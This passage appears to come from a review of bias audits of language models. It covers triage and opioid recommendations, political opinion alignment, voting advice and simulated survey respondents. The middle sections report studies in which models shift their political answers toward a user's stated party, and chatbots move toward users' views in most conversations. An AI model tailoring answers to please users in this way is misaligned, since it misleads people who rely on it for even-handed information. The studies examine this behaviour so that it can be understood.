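The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the added request, Gemini 3 Pro went from never diagnosing the woman correctly to doing so every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from three correct answers in ten to none. The averages are also imprecise because there were only two cases and ten answers per version.

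Sex, origin, occupation and hygiene all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Sex might be a legitimate clue, because the main alternative to epilepsy in such a case is seizures with a psychological cause, which are more common in women. That might justify a slightly lower estimated chance of epilepsy for a woman, but hardly a gap of 45 points.

Aljohani and colleagues had told their models to disregard race, language, insurance and housing, but all four still affected the models' ratings. They did not run the test without this instruction, so it may have reduced the effect. Further training worked better. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases with urgency levels assigned by nurses, the share of ratings that changed with the added context fell from 16.0% to 5.3%.

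The trained model still responded to relevant new information. When the researchers added that a child was having a seizure, it gave a more urgent rating in every case. Its ratings also remained stable on a second set of 245 handbook-style cases, but these may overlap with the 245 cases of the same kind used in its training. Some irrelevant details still affected its ratings. Mentioning a busy night or weekend shift made 10.5% of them less urgent.

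## Pain treatment, where an audit found no difference

Doctors can't measure pain with a scan or a blood test, so they judge it from what patients say and how they behave. In the United States, these judgements have often disadvantaged Black patients. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-department study in which 57% of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 74% of White patients who reported similar pain. A 2026 analysis of more than 100,000 cancer patients, described in CAPC's *Racial variation in pain medication prescriptions*, still found racial differences in the prescribing of strong opioids such as morphine for breast and prostate cancer, but not for pancreatic cancer.

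Hoffman and colleagues looked for a cause in an experiment with 222 White medical students and junior doctors. Each read two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient, and rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10. They also judged 11 false statements about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin. About half the trainees thought at least one was possibly, probably or definitely true. Trainees who believed more of the statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's. Those who believed fewer rated it about half a point higher, so the two biases largely cancelled out in the average.

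Language models learn from text that people with such beliefs helped to write, so researchers expected them to underrate Black patients' pain too.

### Tests of earlier models

In *Q-Pain*, Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI models from before post-training became standard. A clinical expert wrote 50 cases in which the patient should receive an opioid, and the researchers varied the patient's name, race and gender. They then recorded the probability that the model would refuse the drug. GPT-3's probability of refusal was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men, the largest gap between any two groups. GPT-2 mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

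GPT-3's probability of refusing never reached 50%, so with the temperature at zero it would have offered every patient the drug. With random sampling, it would have refused the drug to about 18 more of every thousand Black women than of every thousand White men.

In a later test, Young, Enichen and colleagues' (2024) *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 40 real hospital cases, each in twelve versions covering six racial groups and both sexes. It found no effect of race or sex on the pain ratings or the opioid recommendations. In Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI model shows no racial or sex differences in opioid recommendations*, one of the researchers presents this as evidence that AI can reduce bias. But equal answers on 40 cases don't show whether doctors who use these models would treat patients more equally.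 The researchers also didn't measure a noise floor or match the answers by random seed, so it is unclear how small a difference they could have detected.

*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) repeated Hoffman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, the human trainees 12%, and GPT-4 9%. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race overall, but Black patients were less likely to receive a high rating when the rater endorsed more false statements. That estimate combines the humans and the models, so it is weak evidence about the models alone.

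One large audit found differences in the other direction. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain with 34 descriptions of the patient. Leyfman reports in *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models* that the models often recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients, while also labelling these groups high-risk.

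### Young and Matthews's two studies

In the first of two studies published in November 2026, Young and Matthews gave six cases to four open-weight models small enough to run on one workstation. The cases included a kidney stone, a broken thigh and a migraine. Each case had eight versions, in which the patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name, with two names for each group. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.

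In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. An audit using these cases would find no bias in those two models' ratings because they wouldn't be judging the pain. The researchers therefore replaced the number with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room.

The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning on or off. All 24 configurations answered the original six cases, and 17 of them also answered the 50 cases from *Q-Pain*, for a total of 58,080 answers.

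### Pairing answers on the same seed

A model's random choices depend on a chosen starting number, called the seed. Young and Matthews compared each patient with the White man on the same case and, where possible, with the same seed.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of recommending a strong opioid for one patient and a 52% chance for another, and it recommends the opioid when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. If both patients get the same random number, the answers differ only when it falls between 0.50 and 0.52, which happens 2% of the time. If they get separate numbers, the answers differ half the time, and the 2-point gap is much harder to detect among those random differences.

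Generating a real answer involves many random choices, and the choices behind two paired answers stop matching once their texts diverge. This may be why pairing made little difference when models reasoned at length before answering. For Ministral 3 and Llama 3.2, which answered directly, using the same seed cut flip rates to about a third.

Pairing also makes the noise floor easy to misread, because repeat runs of a prompt use different seeds. When the prompt stated race and sex, Ministral 3 changed its strong-opioid decision in 17.1% of repeat comparisons for the same patient. The rate was 7.6% when the patient changed but the seed didn't, because the random choices matched, and 18.8% when both changed. The fair comparison is between 18.8% and 17.1%, which suggests that most of the changes were noise.

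Bellibatlu and colleagues show how easily noise can look like bias. In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. A wording error affected both counts. In their main test, the noise came from a minority of borderline decisions, and 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision gave the same result in all ten runs. Taking the majority of five answers removed only about 39% of the noise.

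### No difference survived the full correction

Young and Matthews found no significant difference in the first study after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the second, they made 1,386 comparisons with the White man. Before correction, 25 were significant at the usual 5% level, but none remained significant after a correction covering the whole study.

Six differences survived a weaker correction that treated each group of seven comparisons separately. Each group covered one outcome in one configuration, with one set of cases and one type of cue. All six differences favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The *Q-Pain* cases produced 102 of these groups, so about five could contain a false alarm by chance, and the six differences came from five groups.

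Chance is a less convincing explanation for why all six went the same way. When the prompt stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' on average, although the median difference was only 0.03 points. The preference may be real, but its effect on the pain ratings is too small to matter to a patient.

Another apparent preference came from a single name. In the first study, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's when only names identified the patients. The average difference was 0.13 points in comparisons with Greg Baker but 0.01 with Todd Walsh, the other White man. With only one name per group, this could have looked like a bias against White men. (A later section covers the wider effect of the choice of cue.)

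### How large a bias could remain

The evidence of equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. Every difference in ratings was equivalent to zero within one point, but that margin is about twice the bias among the more credulous trainees in Hoffman and colleagues' study. On the *Q-Pain* cases, though, 237 of the 238 differences in ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, and the other narrowly missed that margin. A bias as large as the trainees' is therefore unlikely in these models on these cases.

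For opioids, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which is more than the 17-point human gap for broken limbs. The second study was more precise. On the *Q-Pain* cases, it ruled out differences of 10 points or more in how often models offered an opioid in 229 of 238 comparisons, but it ruled out differences of 5 points or more in only 170.

These results don't show that newer models are fairer than GPT-3, whose largest gap was 1.8 points. When the prompt stated race, a gap would have had to be at least 3 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it in 12 of the 17 configurations. The other five hardly varied their decisions. Young and Matthews suggest that post-training has removed the most direct form of this bias, but their audit could have missed a gap the size of GPT-3's.

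The cases and prompts also limit how far the result applies. Young and Matthews drafted their own six cases with Claude, and no clinician reviewed them. They used one prompt for each set of cases and asked for a short, structured answer, so the models may behave differently with long medical notes or in open conversation. They had found many changed answers in *EQUITRIAGE*, their emergency triage audit, so equal treatment in one medical task doesn't imply it in another.

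The researchers didn't register either study in advance, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. They added the equivalence tests to that study only after its first draft. This is less of a problem in the second study, where readers can apply a stricter margin.

### Differences between models

The choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's race or sex did. When the patient was described as a White man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations, on the same 50 cases. The table shows nine of the 17 configurations. The last column gives the largest difference between the White man and any other patient in how often the model offered an opioid at any dose.

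| Configuration | White man offered an opioid | White man given the high dose | Largest difference in offers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed local copy | 74% | 6% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, online copy | 76% | 31% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | 2.0 |
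| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 34% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% | 0.7 |

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, accounts for the top of the range. Without it, the range is 6% to 53%, still wider than any difference between patients. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B differed by 25 points. One stored its internal numbers less precisely, but the copies also ran on different software with different prompt formatting, so the cause is unclear. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one copy applies to another.

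Logé and colleagues designed the cases so that either dose would be acceptable, and Young and Matthews don't treat the high dose as better or worse care, so the range doesn't measure error. A patient's treatment could still depend heavily on which model the hospital had bought.

That could create racial disparities even if every model ignored race. Suppose a hospital with mostly Black patients used the local copy of Gemma 3 12B, and one with mostly White patients used Gemini 2.5 Flash. If both hospitals followed the models' advice, White patients would receive the high dose far more often, yet a matched-pair audit of either model could find no bias. Access to opioids already differs between communities. *Distribution of opioid analgesics by community racial/ethnic and socioeconomic profiles, 2011-2021* (2025) reports that mostly non-White communities received less of these drugs than mostly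 White ones at every level of deprivation.

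## Political questions and who asks them

On political questions, matching each group's opinions can conflict with treating every user alike. A model that gave Democrats the usual Democratic answer and Republicans the usual Republican one would match both groups' views but fail a matched-pair audit.

### Measuring the match with a group

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and people earning under $30,000 a year. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each option, rather than a single answer, so that they could compare it with the percentage of a group who chose that option.

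They then measured how far the model's percentages were from the group's, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of shifting between neighbouring options that would turn one set of percentages into the other. Suppose a question has four answers, and a group and a model divide like this:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
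| Model | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The running totals are 50%, 80% and 100% for the group, and 20%, 50% and 80% for the model. They differ by 30, 30 and 20 points, so the distance W is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 steps. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1 steps, here 3. The score for the question is

1 − W / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.73

and the model's score for a group is the average over all questions. A perfect match scores 1.

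The distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. A measure that counted only exact matches would give both models the same score.

### Closest to educated liberals, but not very close

Models without post-training were closest to people with moderate views and low incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and well-paid Americans. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which had no post-training, with its text-davinci-003, the newest model in the study.

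| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals, but it matched every group less well than davinci did, with the smallest drop for liberals. The income differences were tiny, with text-davinci-003 scoring 0.708 for people earning $100,000 or more and 0.692 for those earning under $30,000.

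The scores were lower mainly because text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 99%. If 60% of liberals choose one of two answers, a model that always chooses it scores 0.6 for that question, because it leaves out the other 40%. Text-davinci-003 approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although real Democrats were divided. Santurkar and colleagues describe such answers as close to a caricature of the group.

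The lean also varied by topic. Text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion, and all nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. OpenAI has reported that the people who rated answers for an earlier model were mostly young and had degrees, and almost none were over 65. This could explain part of the pattern, but the raters for its commercial models are unknown. (Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly, and a later section takes up that use.)

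These models are several years old, and people seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. More recent evidence from open-ended answers is less uniform. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides.

### Telling the model who is asking

Researchers usually give the model a survey question with no information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether leaving out this information affects the results. Sycophancy here means adjusting an answer to what the user seems to want. They collected 30,990 answers to three questionnaires from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

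One questionnaire was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Another was a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts people into political types. The third was a set of 1,540 Pew survey questions from the same polls that Santurkar and colleagues used, with separate results for Democrats and Republicans. For each survey question, the researchers checked whether the model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'.

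By default, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the full set of survey questions, 57% to 63% of their answers were closer to the Democrats' answers, compared with about half if they had answered at random. The share was higher on questions that divide the parties more, so the researchers used the 500 most partisan questions for the main experiment. They asked these again, adding only an opening sentence about the asker.

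| Opening sentence | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% |
| The asker is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the default |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" | 85% to 93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" | 14% to 43% |

The conservative sentence moved all six models to the Republican side, by 28 to 62 percentage points. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six also crossed the midpoint to the right, and the sixth, GPT-4o, moved towards it. Noise can't explain shifts this large, because repeating the survey questions usually produced the same answer.

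The models could, however, have taken the sentence as an instruction to answer the way a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested prompts in which the asker said they worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. Those sentences are harder to mistake for instructions, and they produced the same pattern with smaller shifts. Role-play may therefore explain some of the main effect, but probably not all of it.

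People also rarely state their party before asking a question. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Other language models played the users, who had different politics but never named their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and they expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Since these users revealed their politics through what they said, the chatbots may have been agreeing with their opinions rather than reacting to the kind of person each user seemed to be.

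### Why the conservative sentence had more effect

Törnberg and Schimmel estimate that the conservative sentence moved the models' answers eight times as far as the progressive one. They suggest that the models already answer as if a left-leaning researcher were asking. If so, describing the asker as a progressive Democrat adds little, and part of the models' default lean is itself sycophancy.

A ceiling effect could produce the same imbalance without any such assumption. If a model already gives the Democratic answer to three-quarters of the questions, a progressive sentence can change only the remaining quarter, while a conservative sentence can change three times as many. The published ranges imply that, after subtracting any answers that moved the other way, the progressive sentence changed 35% to 77% of the answers it could have changed, and the conservative sentence changed 39% to 82%.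 The two sentences may therefore have had about the same effect relative to the number of answers each could change.

The ratio of eight is also fragile. It compares distances rather than shares of answers, and the progressive shift was so small that slight changes in it alter the ratio greatly. In a check that averaged four runs, the progressive sentence brought the models no closer to Democrats on average, while the conservative shift remained in every model. A model that picks one option can't match a divided group exactly, so once it has picked the most typical Democratic answer, it can't get any closer to Democrats.

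The researchers accept that a ceiling fits their data, but they argue against another explanation, that models resist conservative users. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas models committed to left-wing views should have moved less. But a model that starts further left must move further to reach the same endpoint, so some correlation is to be expected whatever the cause. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of statistical significance.

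To test their explanation more directly, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the most Democratic answer 75% of the time and the most Republican one 11%. The 75% figure was much closer to the rate at which they named the Democratic answer for a progressive asker (87%) than for a conservative one (19%).

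This shows that the models associate the default question with a Democratic answer, but not that this association causes their own answers. A model that leans left for other reasons might rate the Democratic answer as the sensible one and so predict that any asker wants it.

Two further tests provide evidence against the idea that the models were mainly trying to please a left-leaning researcher. When asked to describe the person asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, but they rated that person's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the centre of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). In the second test, the askers introduced themselves as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student. If the models were mainly trying to please a left-leaning academic, the retiree and the ordinary American should have received noticeably more conservative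 answers. The answers they received did move to the right, but by less than a tenth as much as those given to the conservative Republican, and the student's hardly changed. However, the retiree and the ordinary American both mentioned a survey, so the models may still have imagined a researcher behind it.

There is strong evidence that these models lean left by default on American partisan questions, and that they defer to a user's party when the user states it. There is much weaker evidence that the default lean comes from a guess about who is asking.

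### When users state their race or gender

Party affiliation is itself a political opinion, so a model that changes its answer for Republicans may not change it for women or Black users. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested all three groups in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. From July to November 2024, they put 573 questions about the US presidential election to 12 models, most of them daily. They asked each question in 22 ways, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Republican", "I am Black", "I am Hispanic" or "I identify as a woman". The study collected 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

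Most answers were short passages of text, so the researchers compared them using an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers. They measured the distance between the lists for answers to the same question, asked on the same day with two different openings. A distance of 0 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are unrelated.

All the models analysed varied their answers with the user's stated identity, by an average distance of about 0.08. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied most and GPT-4 generally least. Whether party mattered more than race depended on the model. GPT-4o's answers changed most when the user named a party and least when the user said "I am White", while the order was almost the reverse for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

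Some of this variation is noise, since answers to unchanged questions fluctuated from day to day even at a temperature of zero. As a rough baseline, the researchers used factual questions about how the election works, where a user's identity should make little difference. Most models' answers varied more than this baseline on questions about the candidates and the election's significance.

The distance measures how much an answer changed but not what changed, so it can't show whether Black users received worse or more left-leaning answers than White users. An example about healthcare suggests that some changes are mild. Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered similar topics for a Democrat, a Republican and a non-binary user, but it gave the Republican more detail on Republican proposals, such as health savings accounts, and mentioned women's reproductive rights only to the non-binary user.

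### Voting advice in Japan

A recommendation to vote for a party is easier to compare across groups than a passage of text. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked models for such recommendations in the week before Japan's general election in February 2026. They invented voters who differed in gender, region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Most also gave an opinion on one of 12 issues, such as defence spending or nuclear power. Each voter asked which of eleven parties to support. The study collected 36,300 observations from five model set-ups, all with web search.

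The table covers the two parties that the researchers analysed in detail. It shows how much more or less often women were told to vote for each party than men were. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) is conservative, despite its name.

| Model | LDP (points) | Communist Party (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | −7.0 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, searching the web and X | −4.1 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, searching the web only | −3.7 | −0.6 |
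| GPT-5 Mini | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The first three LDP gaps are clearly significant, and the last two are not. Only GPT-4o Mini also recommended the Communists significantly more often to women, so the models were not simply recommending far-left parties to women.

The researchers describe demographic effects as ranging from 0.5 to 7.0 points, which is the range of the LDP gaps between men and women. Most regional differences were small, but GPT-4o Mini recommended the LDP to voters in Hokuriku-Shinetsu 9.0 points more often than to voters in Tokyo.

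Opinions mattered far more than gender. Opposing a change to the constitution raised recommendations of the Communist Party by 37 to 98 points compared with giving no opinion, and supporting one raised recommendations of the LDP by 50 to 68 points. Voters would want this from advice based on policy, but it also hides some of the gender gap. Voters with left-wing opinions on defence or nuclear power almost never received a recommendation for the LDP, whatever their gender, so there could be almost no gap among them. Since the figures in the table average over all the opinions, the gaps must have been larger among some other voters. The researchers do not report the gap separately for voters who gave no opinion, for whom gender might matter most.

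When the models had no opinion to base a recommendation on, they did not share a left-wing lean. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the LDP in 41% to 50% of cases, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini mostly declined to choose. A model that leans left on American survey questions may therefore recommend a conservative party in another country.

When given left-wing opinions, the models converged on recommending the Communists, even though on every issue at least one other party held the same position. Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the party's website and newspaper, which AI models can read freely, while major Japanese news outlets block them. But their follow-up tests suggest that live search is only part of the cause. When they turned search off, the effect weakened considerably in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok. In the newer Claude Opus 4.6, left-wing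 opinions raised recommendations of the Communists by 43 points with search and 42 without. The models may have learned the association from their training text, which could include the same website.

### Candidate questionnaires in Denmark

*Researchers*, a 2026 news release from the University of Copenhagen, describes a study that tested both the models' own answers and the advice they give. The study covered several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and used questionnaires that Danish news media give to election candidates so that voters can compare them. On the questions from the 2022 election, all the models were at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

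The researchers then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each should support. The models disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never gave the right-of-centre Conservatives, Venstre or Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The release gives no figures for how often each model recommended the party whose candidate had supplied the answers, which would show how accurate the advice was. Still, the advice did not simply follow the models' own answers, since Liberal Alliance benefited while other parties on the right lost out.

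## Simulated survey answers and ratings of offensive text

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies have language models answer in people's place. These simulated respondents are models told to answer as a person with given characteristics would. Models also replace paid human raters in judging how offensive or polite comments and emails are. In both tasks, bias means reproducing some groups' judgements less accurately than others'. A good simulation's answers should differ between groups about as much as real people's answers do.

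### How researchers simulate a survey

Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many* (2023), introduced the method with GPT-3. It works as follows:

1. Take the characteristics of a real survey participant, such as age, race, gender and political party.
2. Turn them into a short description of a person and give it to the model.
3. Add a survey question and record the model's answer.
4. Repeat this for thousands of participants, then compare the simulated answers with the real ones, both overall and within groups.

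Argyle and colleagues argued that a model has many biases rather than one, each associated with a different kind of person, and that describing that kind of person to it brings out the matching bias. They reported that GPT-3 could accurately reproduce the spread of survey answers within many different groups.

*Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) reported an even closer match on one question. Its simulated voters chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020 in almost the same proportions as participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters. The method drew each voter's traits separately, so a profile could combine traits that seldom go together. These profiles matched the overall vote better than profiles copied from real participants did, so a close match on the total is weak evidence that the individual simulated voters are realistic.

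Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied too little and misrepresented subgroups. They used "feeling thermometer" questions, which ask how warmly a person feels towards some group. According to *Synthetic respondents*, a summary of research in this field, the simulated averages fell within one standard deviation of the real ones. That is a loose standard, since it allows an average to be off by as much as people typically differ from one another. The researchers also estimated how much each personal trait shifted the answers. In the simulated data, 48% of these estimates differed significantly from those in the human data. Some had the opposite sign, so a trait associated with warmer feelings among real people was associated with colder ones in the simulation. The results also changed between versions of the model.

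### How a correct average can hide wrong groups

In an invented country, half the people live in cities and half in the countryside. A policy has slightly more support in the cities. Two simulations get the national figure exactly right:

| | City | Countryside | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| First simulation | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Second simulation | 50% | 50% | 50% |

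Both simulations are wrong about both groups, but a researcher who checked only the last column would miss the errors. The first simulation turns a mild difference between the groups into a large one, and the second removes the difference.

One measure of the exaggeration is the share of the variation in answers that the group explains. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, each real group's average is 0.05 away from the national average of 0.5. The variation between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so where people live explains 1% of it. In the first simulation, the variation between groups is 0.4² = 0.16, which is 64% of the total.

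The first simulation also has too little variety within each group, since hardly anyone in its cities opposes the policy. A simulation can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the variation within them. Bisbee and colleagues also found too little variation overall.

### Comparing models with simple statistics

If 55% of a group agree with a statement, always guessing "agree" is right 55% of the time. A model's accuracy therefore means little until researchers compare it with that of a simple guess. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They used 10 questions from the United States' General Social Survey, on subjects such as abortion, gun permits and trust in banks, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey, asked in 63 countries.

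The researchers compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models mainly with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. They built the table from half of the participants and tested it on the other half. On the American questions, it predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best model equalled it, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was about 9 percentage points worse. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did better than any model, at 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right, while the models got 17% to 25% when they had to give a single answer.

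The models did worse than the table on exact matches, and also when the researchers gave credit for near misses or scored the probability that a model assigned to each person's real answer. The last two measures matter because counting only exact matches could penalize realistic variety, since always giving the most common answer scores higher.

The comparison favours the table in one respect, because the table was built from thousands of real answers to the same questions and the models' prompts contained none. A company needs those answers to build the table, and once it has them it has little reason to simulate them. The result therefore doesn't show that simulations are useless where no survey exists, although the company couldn't check them without real answers.

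The models reproduced overall American opinion much better than they reproduced individual answers, especially when the researchers asked for the percentage chance of each option. The errors in group differences were much like those in the first simulation in the invented country. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to 67% in the models' answers.

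A company might use such a simulation to decide which group to target. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. The model also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of comparisons, respectively. These error rates overstate the problem, because picking the wrong group matters little when the real groups barely differ. It is more serious that the model invents large differences between groups. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated people differed by 74.

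Irrelevant details of the prompt also affected the answers. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions, while noise alone changed 1% to 3%.

### Newer models and opinions that fit together too neatly

Better models still exaggerate how closely survey answers follow party lines. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a Gemma 4 model and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on American surveys. Party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it does among real people, and GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest figure. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans also varied less than half as much within each party as real ones. The researchers ran GPT-6.1-Sol with little reasoning and on a single survey of 14 questions,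 so its exact figures may not hold more widely.

Real people often hold opinions that don't fit their party's line, such as supporting stricter climate policy but opposing higher taxes. In the simulations, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human data. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reports the same tendency across 28 models and 52 questions.

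Adding randomness to simulated answers produces the wrong kind of variety. A real person with an unusual opinion usually still holds it ten days later. When Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, added life stories or told Qwen to avoid stereotypes, the simulated people became less predictable but contradicted themselves. When asked again, they were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people.

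The researchers gave each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a fixed set of values, and fixed issues on which the person departed from the party line. At the same level of consistency, this method reproduced the links between opinions better than the others did. The errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and the gains for GPT-6.1-Sol were only partial.

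### Which groups models simulate less accurately

Most of this research concerns Americans, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 people who took the World Values Survey in Singapore, 30 times each. The questions covered immigration and whether various acts are morally justifiable. The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, but the simulated opinions varied less than those of real Singaporeans and went together in different combinations.

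Lam and colleagues also found that asking all the questions at once was cheaper than asking them in small batches, and at least as accurate. This is some evidence that the very uniform results Bang and colleagues got from GPT-6.1-Sol, which also answered every question at once, were not simply due to asking that way.

Accuracy also varied by group in a separate study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues (2026), which Lam and colleagues describe. Simulations were more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. A low score for such a narrow group may be unreliable, because a survey may include few of its members.

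Scores can also differ between groups because of how much a group's members disagree. Suppose a model has no information about two groups' views, so it gives each of a survey question's four ordered answers a probability of 25%. One group is divided equally among the four answers, and the other unanimously chooses the first. On the matching score from the previous section, where 1 is perfect, the model scores 1 for the divided group and 0.5 for the unanimous one, so it appears to represent the divided group perfectly despite having no information about its views.

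In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked OLMo-3.1-32B what percentage of people would choose each survey answer, then compared its estimates with real opinion in 66 countries and regions. Mongolia had the second-closest match, ahead of most Western countries, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The researchers attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread nearly evenly across the answers.

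They also found that a model's estimate of a group's opinions often conflicts with the answer it gives when playing a member of that group. Across three models, the most likely answer differed between the two methods for 37% of questions. A company that uses the role-played answers therefore can't rely on a check of the estimates.

### Socially acceptable answers

People sometimes give interviewers the answer that sounds best, and models do this too when simulating people. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested two Llama models and GPT-4.1-mini on ten ANES questions. They identified the most socially acceptable answer to nine of the questions in advance. For example, the most acceptable answer on government help with health insurance costs was to increase spending. The simulated respondents chose such answers more often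 than the 5,441 real respondents did.

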